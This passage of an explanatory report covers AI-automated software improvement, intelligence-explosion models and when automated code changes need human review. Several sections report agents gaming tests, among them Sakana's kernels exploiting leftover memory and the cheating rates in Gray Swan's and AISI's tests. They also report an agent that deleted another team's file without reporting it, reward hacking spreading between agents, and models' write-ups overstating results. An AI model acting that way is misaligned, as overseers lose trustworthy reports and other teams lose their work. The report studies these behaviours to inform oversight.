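Language models have the same problem with memory. A model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers it learned in training), stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 billion bytes. To produce one token for one user, a B200 has to read nearly all of them, which takes 17.5 thousandths of a second, so the user gets at most 57 tokens a second. If engineers store each parameter in one byte, the limit doubles to 114. If they instead train a model with 7 billion two-byte parameters to imitate the large one, the limit is about 570. They can also serve many users together, so that each reading of the parameters produces a token for every user. The first two methods can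 make the answers worse, so a fair measure of efficiency compares programs that do the job equally well.

Better training methods also save computing power. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) cites OpenAI's finding that image-recognition programs from 2017 needed one eighteenth as much computing power to run as equally accurate programs from 2012. Efficiency therefore doubled about every 15 months. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard had halved about every eight months.

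### Propose, run, score, keep

AI systems find many such improvements by trial and error. The best-known example is AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how it works. A programmer supplies instructions, working code, and an evaluator, which is a program that scores each attempt. AlphaEvolve then asks language models to change earlier programs from its database. It compiles and runs the new versions, discards those that give wrong results, and adds the best of the rest to the database for the next round. It also keeps some variety among the stored programs, because a slow one may contain an idea that becomes useful later.

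Small gains compound. If the loop keeps 20 changes that each make a program 2 percent faster, the program ends up 1.02²⁰, or about 1.5, times as fast. The loop can also make progress when most proposals fail, since a thousand proposals with a success rate of 1 percent still yield ten improvements. But all thousand have to be tested. Testing a kernel may take seconds on one chip, whereas testing a new training method may occupy many chips for days.

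### What AlphaEvolve found at Google

One of AlphaEvolve's first successes was a rule for assigning jobs to servers. According to VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code*, the rule targets machines that have run out of one resource, such as memory, but still have another available. Suppose a server has ten processor cores and ten units of memory. A job that needs eight cores and two units of memory leaves most of the memory free, but adding a job that needs two cores and eight units would fill the server exactly. By matching jobs to servers better, the rule recovers an average of 0.7 percent of Google's computing resources worldwide, according to Google DeepMind (2025). In a fleet of a million servers, that would be equivalent to adding 7,000.

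AlphaEvolve also sped up a kernel used to train Google's Gemini models by 23 percent, and Google Cloud reports that this cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent. The total saving is small because the kernel was a small part of the work. If it took a share *f* of the training time, then

*f*(1 − 1/1.23) = 0.01,

which gives *f* ≈ 5 percent. So even an infinitely fast version of this kernel would have saved only about 5 percent. To save much more, an AI system has to improve many parts of the program or replace the training method.

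AlphaEvolve also worked on low-level instructions that a compiler had already optimised and that engineers rarely edit by hand. Its changes made one implementation of attention, the step in which a language model relates each token to the ones before it, up to 32.5 percent faster.

AlphaEvolve's change to Google's AI chip, the TPU, removed unnecessary bits from a circuit used to multiply grids of numbers. A circuit that multiplies two four-digit binary numbers, for example, needs only eight binary digits for the result, because the largest product is 15 × 15 = 225. If it carried ten, two would be unnecessary. Google's circuit was already highly optimised, so its unnecessary bits must have been harder to spot. AlphaEvolve proposed the change in Verilog, and Google's designers checked that it was correct before including it in a future chip. Strictly speaking, this was hardware design, because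 it did not improve the TPUs Google already had.

A year later, Google DeepMind (2026) reported that AlphaEvolve was a regular tool for TPU design and that the next generation of the chips included a counterintuitive circuit it had proposed. AlphaEvolve also took two days to find better rules for deciding which data to keep in fast memory, a job that had taken people months. Storing an item in Google's Spanner database causes extra writing, which AlphaEvolve reduced by 20 percent.

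### Kernels in 2026

General-purpose agents can now write kernels that compete with the work of specialists. *Making LLMs Optimize Multi-Scenario CUDA Kernels Like Experts* (2026) reports that agents' kernels sometimes match or beat cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for matrix calculations. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026), a team of agents wrote, debugged and tuned kernels for the B200. People wrote none of the code in CUDA, NVIDIA's system for programming its chips. The agents started from a plain version of each calculation, a test command and a set of reusable notes on optimisation.

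They used about 1.9 billion tokens. At an illustrative price of $5 per million tokens, that would cost $9,500, less than a fifth of the cost of one installed GPU in Binder's model. A company that runs the same kernel on thousands of GPUs could recover that cost from a very small gain in speed.

*Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) describes contest entries for five kinds of B200 kernel. The entries ran between 1.12 and 29.68 times as fast as the baseline. The larger figure mostly reflects how slow the baseline was. A kernel already using more than 3.4 percent of the chip's capacity could not become 29.68 times as fast unless the new version also did less work. The smaller figure is closer to what an agent might gain on code that experts have already tuned.

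For those entries, people chose reference code, interpreted measurements and decided which versions to keep. When agents worked alone, their kernels were slower. The agents in *Agentic Kernel Optimization* did well without hand-written code, but people had designed their workflow and the correctness tests.

### Agents that edit their own code

An agent consists of a language model and the ordinary code around it, which supplies tools, prompts and memory. The agent can rewrite that code without retraining the model. In 2025, researchers at the University of British Columbia and Sakana AI tested this with the Darwin Gödel Machine. The agent proposed changes to its own code, and the researchers' system scored each new version on programming tasks and archived the working ones as possible starting points for later versions. The agent's score on SWE-bench, a test based on real software bugs, rose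 from 20 to 50 percent. Its changes included better tools for editing files and a way to compare several attempted solutions. The language model stayed the same throughout, so the gain came from using the model better.

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, let an AI agent edit the code that trains a small language model. The agent made a change, trained the model for five minutes and kept the change if the result improved. In about two days it tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. Together, these cut the time needed to train a larger model to the level of GPT-2, a 2019 system, by 11 percent, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

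According to *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, the successful changes included adjusting constants in the training algorithm and adding a multiplier to one step of attention. One kind of change only picked a different random starting point, which can raise a score by luck. Karpathy called the adjustments real but not ground-breaking, and found the agents "cagey" about open-ended ideas.

OpenAI has used a model to improve the software that serves it to customers. Engineering Leadership's *How OpenAI Optimized AI Agents For Scale* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol helped improve the company's production kernels, as part of work that cut serving costs by 20 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol also worked on speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the main model checks them all in one pass. When the guesses are right, the system produces several tokens for one reading of the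 main model's parameters. GPT-5.6 Sol on its own improved the small model's training, which raised token-generation efficiency by more than 15 percent.

### The software feedback loop

Eth and Davidson ask what would happen if AI systems did all AI research on a fixed stock of chips. If the software became twice as efficient, the same chips could run twice as many AI researchers. But the easiest improvements come first, so each further gain takes more research. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on which effect is stronger.

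Let *r* be the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. Suppose the first doubling of research takes 12 months. The next doubling needs twice as much new research, but the AI researchers now work 2^*r* times as fast, so it takes

12 × 2/2^*r* months.

Every later step changes the time by the same factor. The table shows three steps, assuming for simplicity that improvements arrive only at the end of each step.

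| Step | Time if *r* = 0.7 | Efficiency afterwards | Time if *r* = 1.3 | Efficiency afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0 months | 1.6 times | 12.0 months | 2.5 times |
| 2 | 14.8 months | 2.6 times | 9.7 months | 6.1 times |
| 3 | 18.2 months | 4.3 times | 7.9 months | 14.9 times |

With *r* at 0.7, AI keeps improving but more and more slowly. With *r* at exactly 1, every step takes a year. With *r* at 1.3, each step takes less time than the last, which Eth and Davidson call a software intelligence explosion. The formula then implies that efficiency becomes infinite after a little over five years, which is impossible, so *r* would have to fall below 1 at some point.

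Researchers can estimate *r* by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research has grown. If efficiency doubled every 15 months while total research doubled every 18, *r* would be 18/15, or 1.2. Eth and Davidson measure research by the number of human researchers and conclude that *r* is probably above 1. In a later paper for Forethought, Davidson and Tom Houlden use a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle. Because that range includes values both below and above 1, the loop could either slow down or speed up.

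Both parts of the comparison are hard to measure. Efficiency figures miss improvements such as the training that turned GPT-3.5 into ChatGPT, so they may understate progress. But computing power grew along with the number of researchers, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from more chips for experiments. Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, argue that the debate rests on weaker data and assumptions than most people realise, and that the best way to improve the evidence is to run experiments.

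### Experiments need chips

A million AI researchers would be of limited use if they all had to wait for the same few chips to test their ideas. A simple way to include this in the model is to make the speed of research

*L*^*a* × *C*^(1−*a*),

where *L* is the number of AI researchers, *C* is the computing power available for experiments, and *a*, between 0 and 1, is the weight on researchers. If *C* is fixed, doubling *L* speeds up research by only 2^*a*. Progress then accelerates only if *a* × *r* is greater than 1. With *r* at 1.3 and *a* at 0.5, the product is 0.65, and the second step takes 15.3 months instead of 9.7. The explosion has become a slowdown.

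Eth and Davidson reply that better software also lets experiments run with less computation. If every doubling of efficiency halves the computation an experiment needs, the same chips can run twice as many experiments, and the condition goes back to *r* > 1. This works if researchers can learn what they need from experiments of a fixed kind. But if they have to test ideas on models nearly as large as the best ones, and those models keep growing, the number of useful experiments may not rise.

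In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from four AI companies to examine whether extra researchers can substitute for computing power. When they counted all computing power used for research, extra researchers appeared to be a good substitute. When they counted how many experiments that computing power could run at the scale of the latest models, extra researchers were hardly a substitute at all. The data therefore support either conclusion, depending on how large an experiment must be to be useful.

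Another 2025 study, led by Hans Gundlach at MIT, supports the sceptics. It found that most of the gain in training efficiency since 2012 came from changes whose benefit grows with computing power. One was the transformer, the design behind current language models. A lab with no new chips might have missed much of that gain, and might not have noticed in small experiments how valuable the transformer was.

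Training time could also slow the loop. If a new model takes three months to train, AI researchers have to wait that long to use it, however fast they work. Better training methods could shorten this to six weeks, then three. Developers have usually used the time saved to train larger models, but they could keep training runs short if speed mattered more. Some improvements need no retraining, including faster kernels and changes like those the Darwin Gödel Machine made.

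### Choosing experiments well

Another way to cope with a shortage of chips is to run fewer unhelpful experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI systems avoid such experiments on eight research tasks, such as choosing training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. The system being tested could only design experiments and interpret the results, while the same separate coding agent did the programming in every run. Each attempt had 40 hours on one H100 GPU.

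Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts to attempt the tasks with the same coding agent, with at least two experts per task, and compared the model with the best expert attempt. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient, so it would need about 17 GPU-hours to reach a score that took the expert 40. This estimate is uncertain because there were so few tasks, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37. A run cost $282 on average with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert.

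This measure of efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but the models' final scores have doubled every 14.6 months. These rates can differ because progress usually slows late in a run, so a slightly better researcher may reach the expert's final score much earlier. The slower rate is more relevant if the goal is a much better result rather than the same result sooner.

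When Jaffe and Sherburn put the three-month trend into the AI Futures Model, a forecasting model, the estimated probability that getting better at choosing experiments would be enough to sustain accelerating progress rose from 51 to 88 percent. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that research at a leading company improves at the same rate as work on one GPU with quick, reliable scores. When they hid the scoring method on four tasks, an earlier model, Opus 5.0, was about half as efficient, though four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop.

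Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 final submissions from the models and found none with a component that was new to the research literature. The better ones mostly combined or modified known methods. The experts' submissions had no new components either, so the tasks may not have called for invention. The strongest experts measured how much scores varied by chance and ignored any single improvement smaller than that, which the models often failed to do.

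### How much research can AI do alone?

Agents already do a large share of the routine work at OpenAI. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. People still set priorities, judged which results to pursue and decided which systems to scale up. The company named computing power as another limit on progress, which may matter more as agents remove other bottlenecks.

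Two months later, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often the agents succeed without help. In October they completed 46 percent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) adds that the rate for tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13 to 35 percent. Researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so the increases may not be entirely due to better agents.

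Success also depends on the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25 percent of the time at writing code to run and serve models, the kind of code GPT-5.6 Sol improved. The low success rate is compatible with that improvement because a company can run many attempts at an important kernel and keep the fastest correct one, whereas a researcher who hands over a task once needs that attempt to work.

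OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents. The median answer was 30 percent of their team's computing power or 40 percent of its staff. If the first answer is right, having the agents is worth about as much as multiplying the team's computing power by 1.4 (1/0.7). The question was hypothetical, but the answers suggest that AI labour can already make up for having somewhat fewer chips.

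*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test by Epoch AI. Two models were asked to invent a training technique as good as one that people had recently published and the models had never seen. In the human technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Each of the two models had 3,000 GPU-hours, 75 times as many as in TasteVal, and no internet access.

GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, or 35 percent without accounting for the fact that its method made training much slower. Its ideas seem to have come from existing methods. Claude Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. Both models' write-ups overstated the results, so people had to check them.

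Newer models that had probably seen the published method in training still didn't match it. GPT-6 Astra did best by partly rebuilding the method from memory, while Claude Fable 5.1 tried it and gave up after several bad results. This suggests the models had trouble both thinking of good ideas and carrying them out. But the test used only one human method, so it can't show how often AI would fail to invent others.

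AI agents also struggle with open-ended questions. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies based on unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had posed the questions rejected both results.

Together, these studies suggest that AI is good at improving a program when a quick test can score each attempt, which already covers a lot of useful work on kernels, scheduling and training settings. It is much weaker at finding new methods, which have provided many of the largest past gains. Since Eth and Davidson's loop begins only when AI can do all of AI research, today's results don't test whether *r* is above 1. They do show rapid improvement, and AI's weaknesses may not last long.

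### The ceiling on existing chips

The limit is clearest for kernels. *AutoKernel* (2026) reports that FlashAttention-2, an expert-written program for attention, reached 50 to 73 percent of the theoretical maximum speed of NVIDIA's A100. Its successor, FlashAttention-3, reached 85 percent on the H100. A rewrite that does the same arithmetic could therefore make FlashAttention-3 at most 1/0.85, or about 1.18, times as fast.

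The same reasoning applies to the 70-billion-parameter model. Each token takes about two operations per parameter, or 140 billion in all. A B200 could therefore produce at most

2,250 trillion/140 billion ≈ 16,000 tokens a second.

To reach its limit of about 16,000 tokens a second, the chip would have to serve about 280 users at 57 tokens a second each, so that the arithmetic takes as long as reading the model's parameters. In practice it would produce fewer tokens, because it also has to store and read a record of each user's conversation. Once the kernels are close to this limit, further gains have to come from changing the calculation itself, for example by using a smaller model or numbers with fewer bits.

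Nobody knows how far such changes could go, but the human brain offers a rough comparison. Carlsmith's central estimate is that matching it would take 10¹⁵ operations a second. Thirty years is about a billion seconds, so a person's first 30 years of learning take the equivalent of about 10²⁴ operations. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ to train Grok 4 in 2025, or 500 times as many. If training could become as efficient as the brain, its efficiency could double about nine times. Carlsmith's range for the brain is wide, so the gap could be anywhere from fivefold to 50,000-fold. The comparison also leaves out what evolution built into the brain, and the best possible software might be more efficient than the brain.

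Finally, chips wear out. If a share *p* of them fails for good each year, software has to become 1/(1 − *p*) times as efficient every year just to keep total output steady. In the worst case from Meta's records, *p* is 0.09 and the required gain is about 10 percent a year, well below the recent pace of improvement. But if software can improve only *G*-fold in total, it can make up for the lost chips for no longer than

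*t* = ln *G*/−ln(1 − *p*) years.

A fivefold improvement in software would make up for lost hardware capacity for 17 years, and a 500-fold improvement would do so for 66 years, if the AI population used the entire gain for this rather than to run more copies. Even 17 years is optimistic, because equipment fails more often as it ages.

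## When does automated code improvement need a person to check it?

An agent that rewrites code in a loop keeps any change its checker accepts, including mistakes the checker misses. A program can check every change to some code with certainty, but for other code, tests only approximate what people want. In open-ended research, the only test may be an expert's opinion.

### When a proof can settle it

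A proof assistant is a program that checks mathematical proofs. In Lean, a widely used one, a small core program confirms that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The check is the same whether a person or an AI system wrote the proof.

November 2026 brought a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, referred briefly on 21 November to a Lean proof that had come via Anthropic's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which is closely tied to the way prime numbers are spread out. Nobody has to read such a proof to know that it is valid, but someone has to read the statement it proves. In Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, the hypothesis says that for every complex number *s*,

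if *ζ*(*s*) = 0, *s* ≠ 1, and *s* is not −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of *s* is ½.

A mathematician can compare this statement with a textbook in a few minutes. The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so the library assigns one there and the condition *s* ≠ 1 excludes that point. Such conventions can make a formal statement mean something other than what it seems to. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 2 − 3 is 0. If a programmer used natural numbers for a bank balance, Lean could prove that the balance never goes negative, even when the customer spends more than the account holds.

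An incomplete specification causes the same trouble in a program as it did in the shop's till. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in increasing order, an agent can make the program very fast by having it always return an empty list. To prevent this, the specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input.

The old program can often serve as the specification, as the RTL does in equivalence checking for circuits. But requiring identical output is too strict for most AI kernels, because computers round numbers. The usual 16-bit format has no number between 2,048 and 2,050, so (2,048 + 1) + 1 comes out as 2,048, while 2,048 + (1 + 1) comes out as 2,050. A faster kernel usually adds numbers in a different order, so its results differ slightly from the old ones. Someone has to decide how large a difference to accept, and in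 practice engineers then test the kernel on sample inputs.

A proof also covers only the properties in its statement. An encryption program can give the right output for every input and still reveal its secret key through the time it takes to run.

Proofs used to be too expensive for most software. The proof for seL4, an operating-system core of about 8,700 lines, was completed in 2009 and took roughly 20 person-years. If AI systems can write such proofs cheaply, companies could prove that far more of their code meets its specifications, and people could read the specifications instead of the programs.

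### When tests stand in for the goal

In February 2025, Sakana AI announced an agent that wrote CUDA kernels and reported that many of them ran 10 to 100 times as fast as ordinary code. Outside programmers soon reran some of the kernels and found that one listed as about 150 times as fast was actually about three times slower.

The fault was in the test program, which computed the correct answer first and left it in the GPU's memory. A kernel that did almost no work could then receive the same stretch of memory for its output, and the test would find the correct answer there. Sakana acknowledged the problem and revised its claims.

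This can happen even if the agent doesn't intend to deceive anyone. Suppose 1,000 candidate kernels include 20 that are really 1.5 times as fast and one that makes the timer wrongly report 100 times. A random choice has a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking the false one, but a system that keeps the highest score picks it every time. The harder a system searches, the more likely it is to find a measurement flaw like this.

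Some false speed gains are easy to catch automatically because they would exceed the chip's maximum speed. Doubling the speed of FlashAttention-3 would do so, so if a new version appears twice as fast in a test, either the test is wrong or the kernel has skipped some work. This check would miss smaller false gains that stay within the chip's limit.

The security start-up Gray Swan measures how often agents cheat. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test, which has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of program files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and didn't report it, but would have received full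 marks on a test that measured only free space.

The rates below come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and, for the Claude models, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash, from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
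| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The best models rarely cheat, so making models more capable doesn't inevitably lead to cheating on this scale. But even a rate of 0.8 percent matters when a system makes thousands of attempts and keeps the ones that score highest. The rate in a real codebase could be higher or lower, depending on how many loopholes the tests leave.

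*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute also found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, all five models in the institute's cybersecurity tests tried to cheat, and GPT-5.4 had a cheating rate of 14.1 percent.

Detecting cheating takes work. The American standards agency NIST used an automated tool to search records of agents' work on coding benchmarks, then had people confirm every case it reported. The agency warns that the tool may have missed some. Efroni (2026) notes in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable. Efroni's tests instead contain deliberate loopholes that record their own use, so a program can count how often agents exploit them. The count is reliable for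 the planted loopholes, but not for those that nobody knows about.

### When the goal is a judgement

No test program can determine whether a new research idea is worthwhile, so Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, asked the people best placed to judge. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave them to agents running Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about controlling a language model's persona, and the other was about detecting when a model for tables of data is given data unlike its training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to GPUs.

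The agents reviewed the literature, repaired broken GPU environments and ran hundreds of experiments without help. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as conference reviewers would. They gave the first paper 2 out of 6, a reject, and the second 1 out of 6, a strong reject.

The agents started with hypotheses much like the authors' own but dropped them after small, weak experiments. One planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the second paper, saw "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy" in how the agent tried a few signals, failed, and concluded that no useful signal existed.

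Both papers failed because their experiments didn't answer the research question, and it took someone who understood the question to see how serious that was. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results, and the agents withdrew their more marketable claims when the evidence went against them. A checker that looked only for false results could therefore have passed both papers.

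Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers, who had already chosen their own approaches, knew that AI had written the papers. A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same way. Expert judgement is also inconsistent. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees, which disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had repeated the process.

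### How rare errors accumulate

A checker that is right most of the time can still let a good deal of damage through. Suppose agents produce 1,000 changes that pass the tests, 1 percent of those changes are harmful, and a checker catches 90 percent of the harmful ones. The number that get through is, on average,

1,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 1.

Karpathy's agent kept about 20 changes in two days, so a hundred agents working at that pace would produce 1,000 changes a day. If each change independently has a 0.1 percent chance of containing a flaw that automated checks miss, the chance that at least one flawed change gets through in a day is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63 percent.

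A second checker might also catch 90 percent of harmful changes. If its mistakes are unrelated to the first one's, it catches nine tenths of what the first missed, and only one harmful change gets through in every 10,000 changes. But if there are 8 percent of harmful changes that neither checker can recognise, the second checker helps much less. Each could still catch 90 percent on its own, missing those 8 percent and another 2 percent, but together they would miss just over 8 percent.

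| Checking | Harmful changes that get through, per 1,000 changes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| One checker | 1.0 | 63% |
| Two checkers with unrelated mistakes | 0.1 | 10% |
| Two checkers that share most blind spots | 0.8 | 55% |
| Two checkers with identical blind spots | 1.0 | 63% |

A third or a tenth checker with the same 8 percent blind spot would barely help. The company might not notice, because the checkers would agree on nearly every change, just as excellent checkers would.

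Agents that share their work can also copy one another's harmful changes, whereas the example treats each change as a separate accident. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated in the first round, before seeing anyone else's work. Of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated too. The habit carried over to new problems with no teammates' work to look at, where 70 percent of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 percent of agents that had not.

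Even after an AI reviewer rejected a cheat, 34 percent of agents went on to cheat. Many self-improving systems keep an archive of earlier attempts for agents to build on, so removing a rejected cheat from the archive is safer than leaving it there with a warning.

The most damaging change may be one that weakens the checker. If it lowered the share of harmful changes the checker catches from 90 to 80 percent, the checker would miss two of the 10 harmful changes in the next 1,000, instead of one.

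### Is human review the bottleneck?

If people had to read every change, they could easily become the slowest part of the process. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose chief technology officer decided in June 2025 to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which other developers normally review before merging. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

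The company reached its target after ten months. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3. To separate the effect of AI from other changes at the company, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI tools with the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. By this stricter measure, AI raised output about 1.5-fold.

The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, because the company also had more active developers, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 percent.

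In absolute terms, people wrote comments on more changes than before, since 21 percent of 3.1 is more than 39 percent of 1. But the number of changes that nobody reviewed grew about ninefold:

(0.32 × 3.1)/0.11 ≈ 9.

Quality did not obviously suffer. The share of changes that developers later had to undo stayed flat, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These measures are coarse, as He and colleagues point out, and can miss security holes, slow decay and code that nobody understands. The company is also a favourable case because it has unlimited budgets for AI tools. Human review slowed AI-written changes, which took about 20 percent longer to get from first human review to merging. But it didn't hold back output for long, because the company let many changes skip it.

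Human review also seems to be declining in some AI research code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source projects from 224 organisations. Throughout the study period, people reviewed about 80 percent of changes that showed no trace of AI. For "fleet operators", the accounts with the strongest signs of automation, the rate fell from about 50 percent to below 30 percent. These accounts had less review even before AI agents were common, so automation can explain only part of the gap.

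In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied what happens after developers write code, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because many developers who appear not to use AI now use it privately. With all the tools combined, developers saved 180 percent more code changes, but worked on only 50 percent more projects and published only 30 percent more releases. App stores received more new apps, but total use of new apps didn't increase.

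Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which AI's output and human effort substitute poorly for each other. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. In a simple version that gives both inputs equal weight, output is

*Y* = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3),

where *A* is the code that AI helps to produce and *H* is the human work that follows, both starting at 1. If *A* doubles and *H* stays the same, output rises by 21 percent. Even unlimited code would raise it by only 26 percent.

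Human work in this model includes reviewing code, putting a release together and deciding when to launch it, so the study doesn't show how much of the delay comes from review alone. The study may also overstate the problem for code that speeds up AI. For example, a faster kernel needs no launch or new customers, so a company can use it the same day it passes its tests. That makes it tempting to drop the human check.

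### Could AI do the reviewing?

AI reviewers are cheap and can read every change. At the illustrative price of $5 per million tokens, reading a change with 20,000 tokens of surrounding code costs 10 cents, while ten minutes of a person's time at $60 an hour costs $10. An AI reviewer also checks the last change of the day as carefully as the first, whereas many human reviewers at He's company approved changes without comment.

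AI reviewers can also find real faults. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, a separate AI reviewer that saw only the finished papers never recommended acceptance and raised many of the same objections as the human experts. Both papers were bad, so this doesn't show that it could recognise a good one. It also listed the fatal objections among many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again.

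Giving the agents several reviewers created another problem. An outside tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its recommendations too much weight. An agent that can choose which reviewer to believe can easily disregard the others.

A more basic objection is that AI reviewers may share blind spots with one another and with the AI that wrote the code, because developers train their models on much of the same text with similar methods. In 2025, Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models and found that, on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Random errors on a question with four options would match a third of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

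The figure comes from testing older models on quiz questions, so it can't be used directly in the accumulation example. But it is evidence against assuming that two AI reviewers make unrelated mistakes. People share blind spots too, since programmers learn from the same books and trust the same colleagues. A human reviewer is still useful because their blind spots differ from the AI's, even if they miss more faults overall.

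Varying the evidence that checkers use may help more than varying the model. One checker could read the code, another could run it on random inputs, and a third could time it with a clock that the agent can't reach. If a kernel copies its answer from leftover memory, a convincing comment in the code might fool every AI reader, but clearing the memory before the test would expose the copying. Yoshioka's check on analog circuits worked this way, by recalculating results from the raw simulation data.

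### Where OpenAI requires a review

AI companies also have to decide when a whole model is safe enough to use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release.

In the research stage, software handles emergencies. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) reports that OpenAI's training has no internet connection, and that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. After an order to halt, the system cuts off a research job's output within 35 seconds. A committee could not react that fast, but it can decide whether to restart the job.

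Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees these decisions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that follows OpenAI's restructuring, quotes court testimony from the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model.

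OpenAI also wants checks earlier in the process. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a leading model. Gaps in the scoring during such a run can teach a model to cheat. The company says it is still working towards full safety cases like those for aircraft and nuclear plants.

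These reviews apply to models, not to each edit of the code behind them. Agents may have made thousands of changes to a model's training software before its review. The review can detect the combined effect of those changes on the model's behaviour, but it is a poor way to find a single bad change.

### What to automate, what to sample and what to leave to people

Let *p* be the share of changes that are harmful, *c* the share of those that the automatic checker catches, *h* the share of the rest that a person would notice, and *D* the damage from one harmful change. Reading a change costs *R*, and it is worth doing if

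*p*(1 − *c*)*hD* > *R*.

With the figures from the accumulation example, a reviewer who notices half of the remaining faults and costs $50 per change is worth paying only if a harmful change does more than $100,000 of damage. If the reviewer approves changes without reading them, *h* is almost zero, and the review isn't worth its cost at any plausible level of damage.

The damage from a mistake depends largely on whether the company can undo the change. A faulty scheduling rule does little damage if it runs on a few servers first and the company can restore the old rule within minutes. A mistake in a circuit does far more damage once the design has been sent for manufacturing.

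| Kind of change | Automatic check | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| A rewrite that must give identical results | Proof that both versions agree | Confirm the formal statement once |
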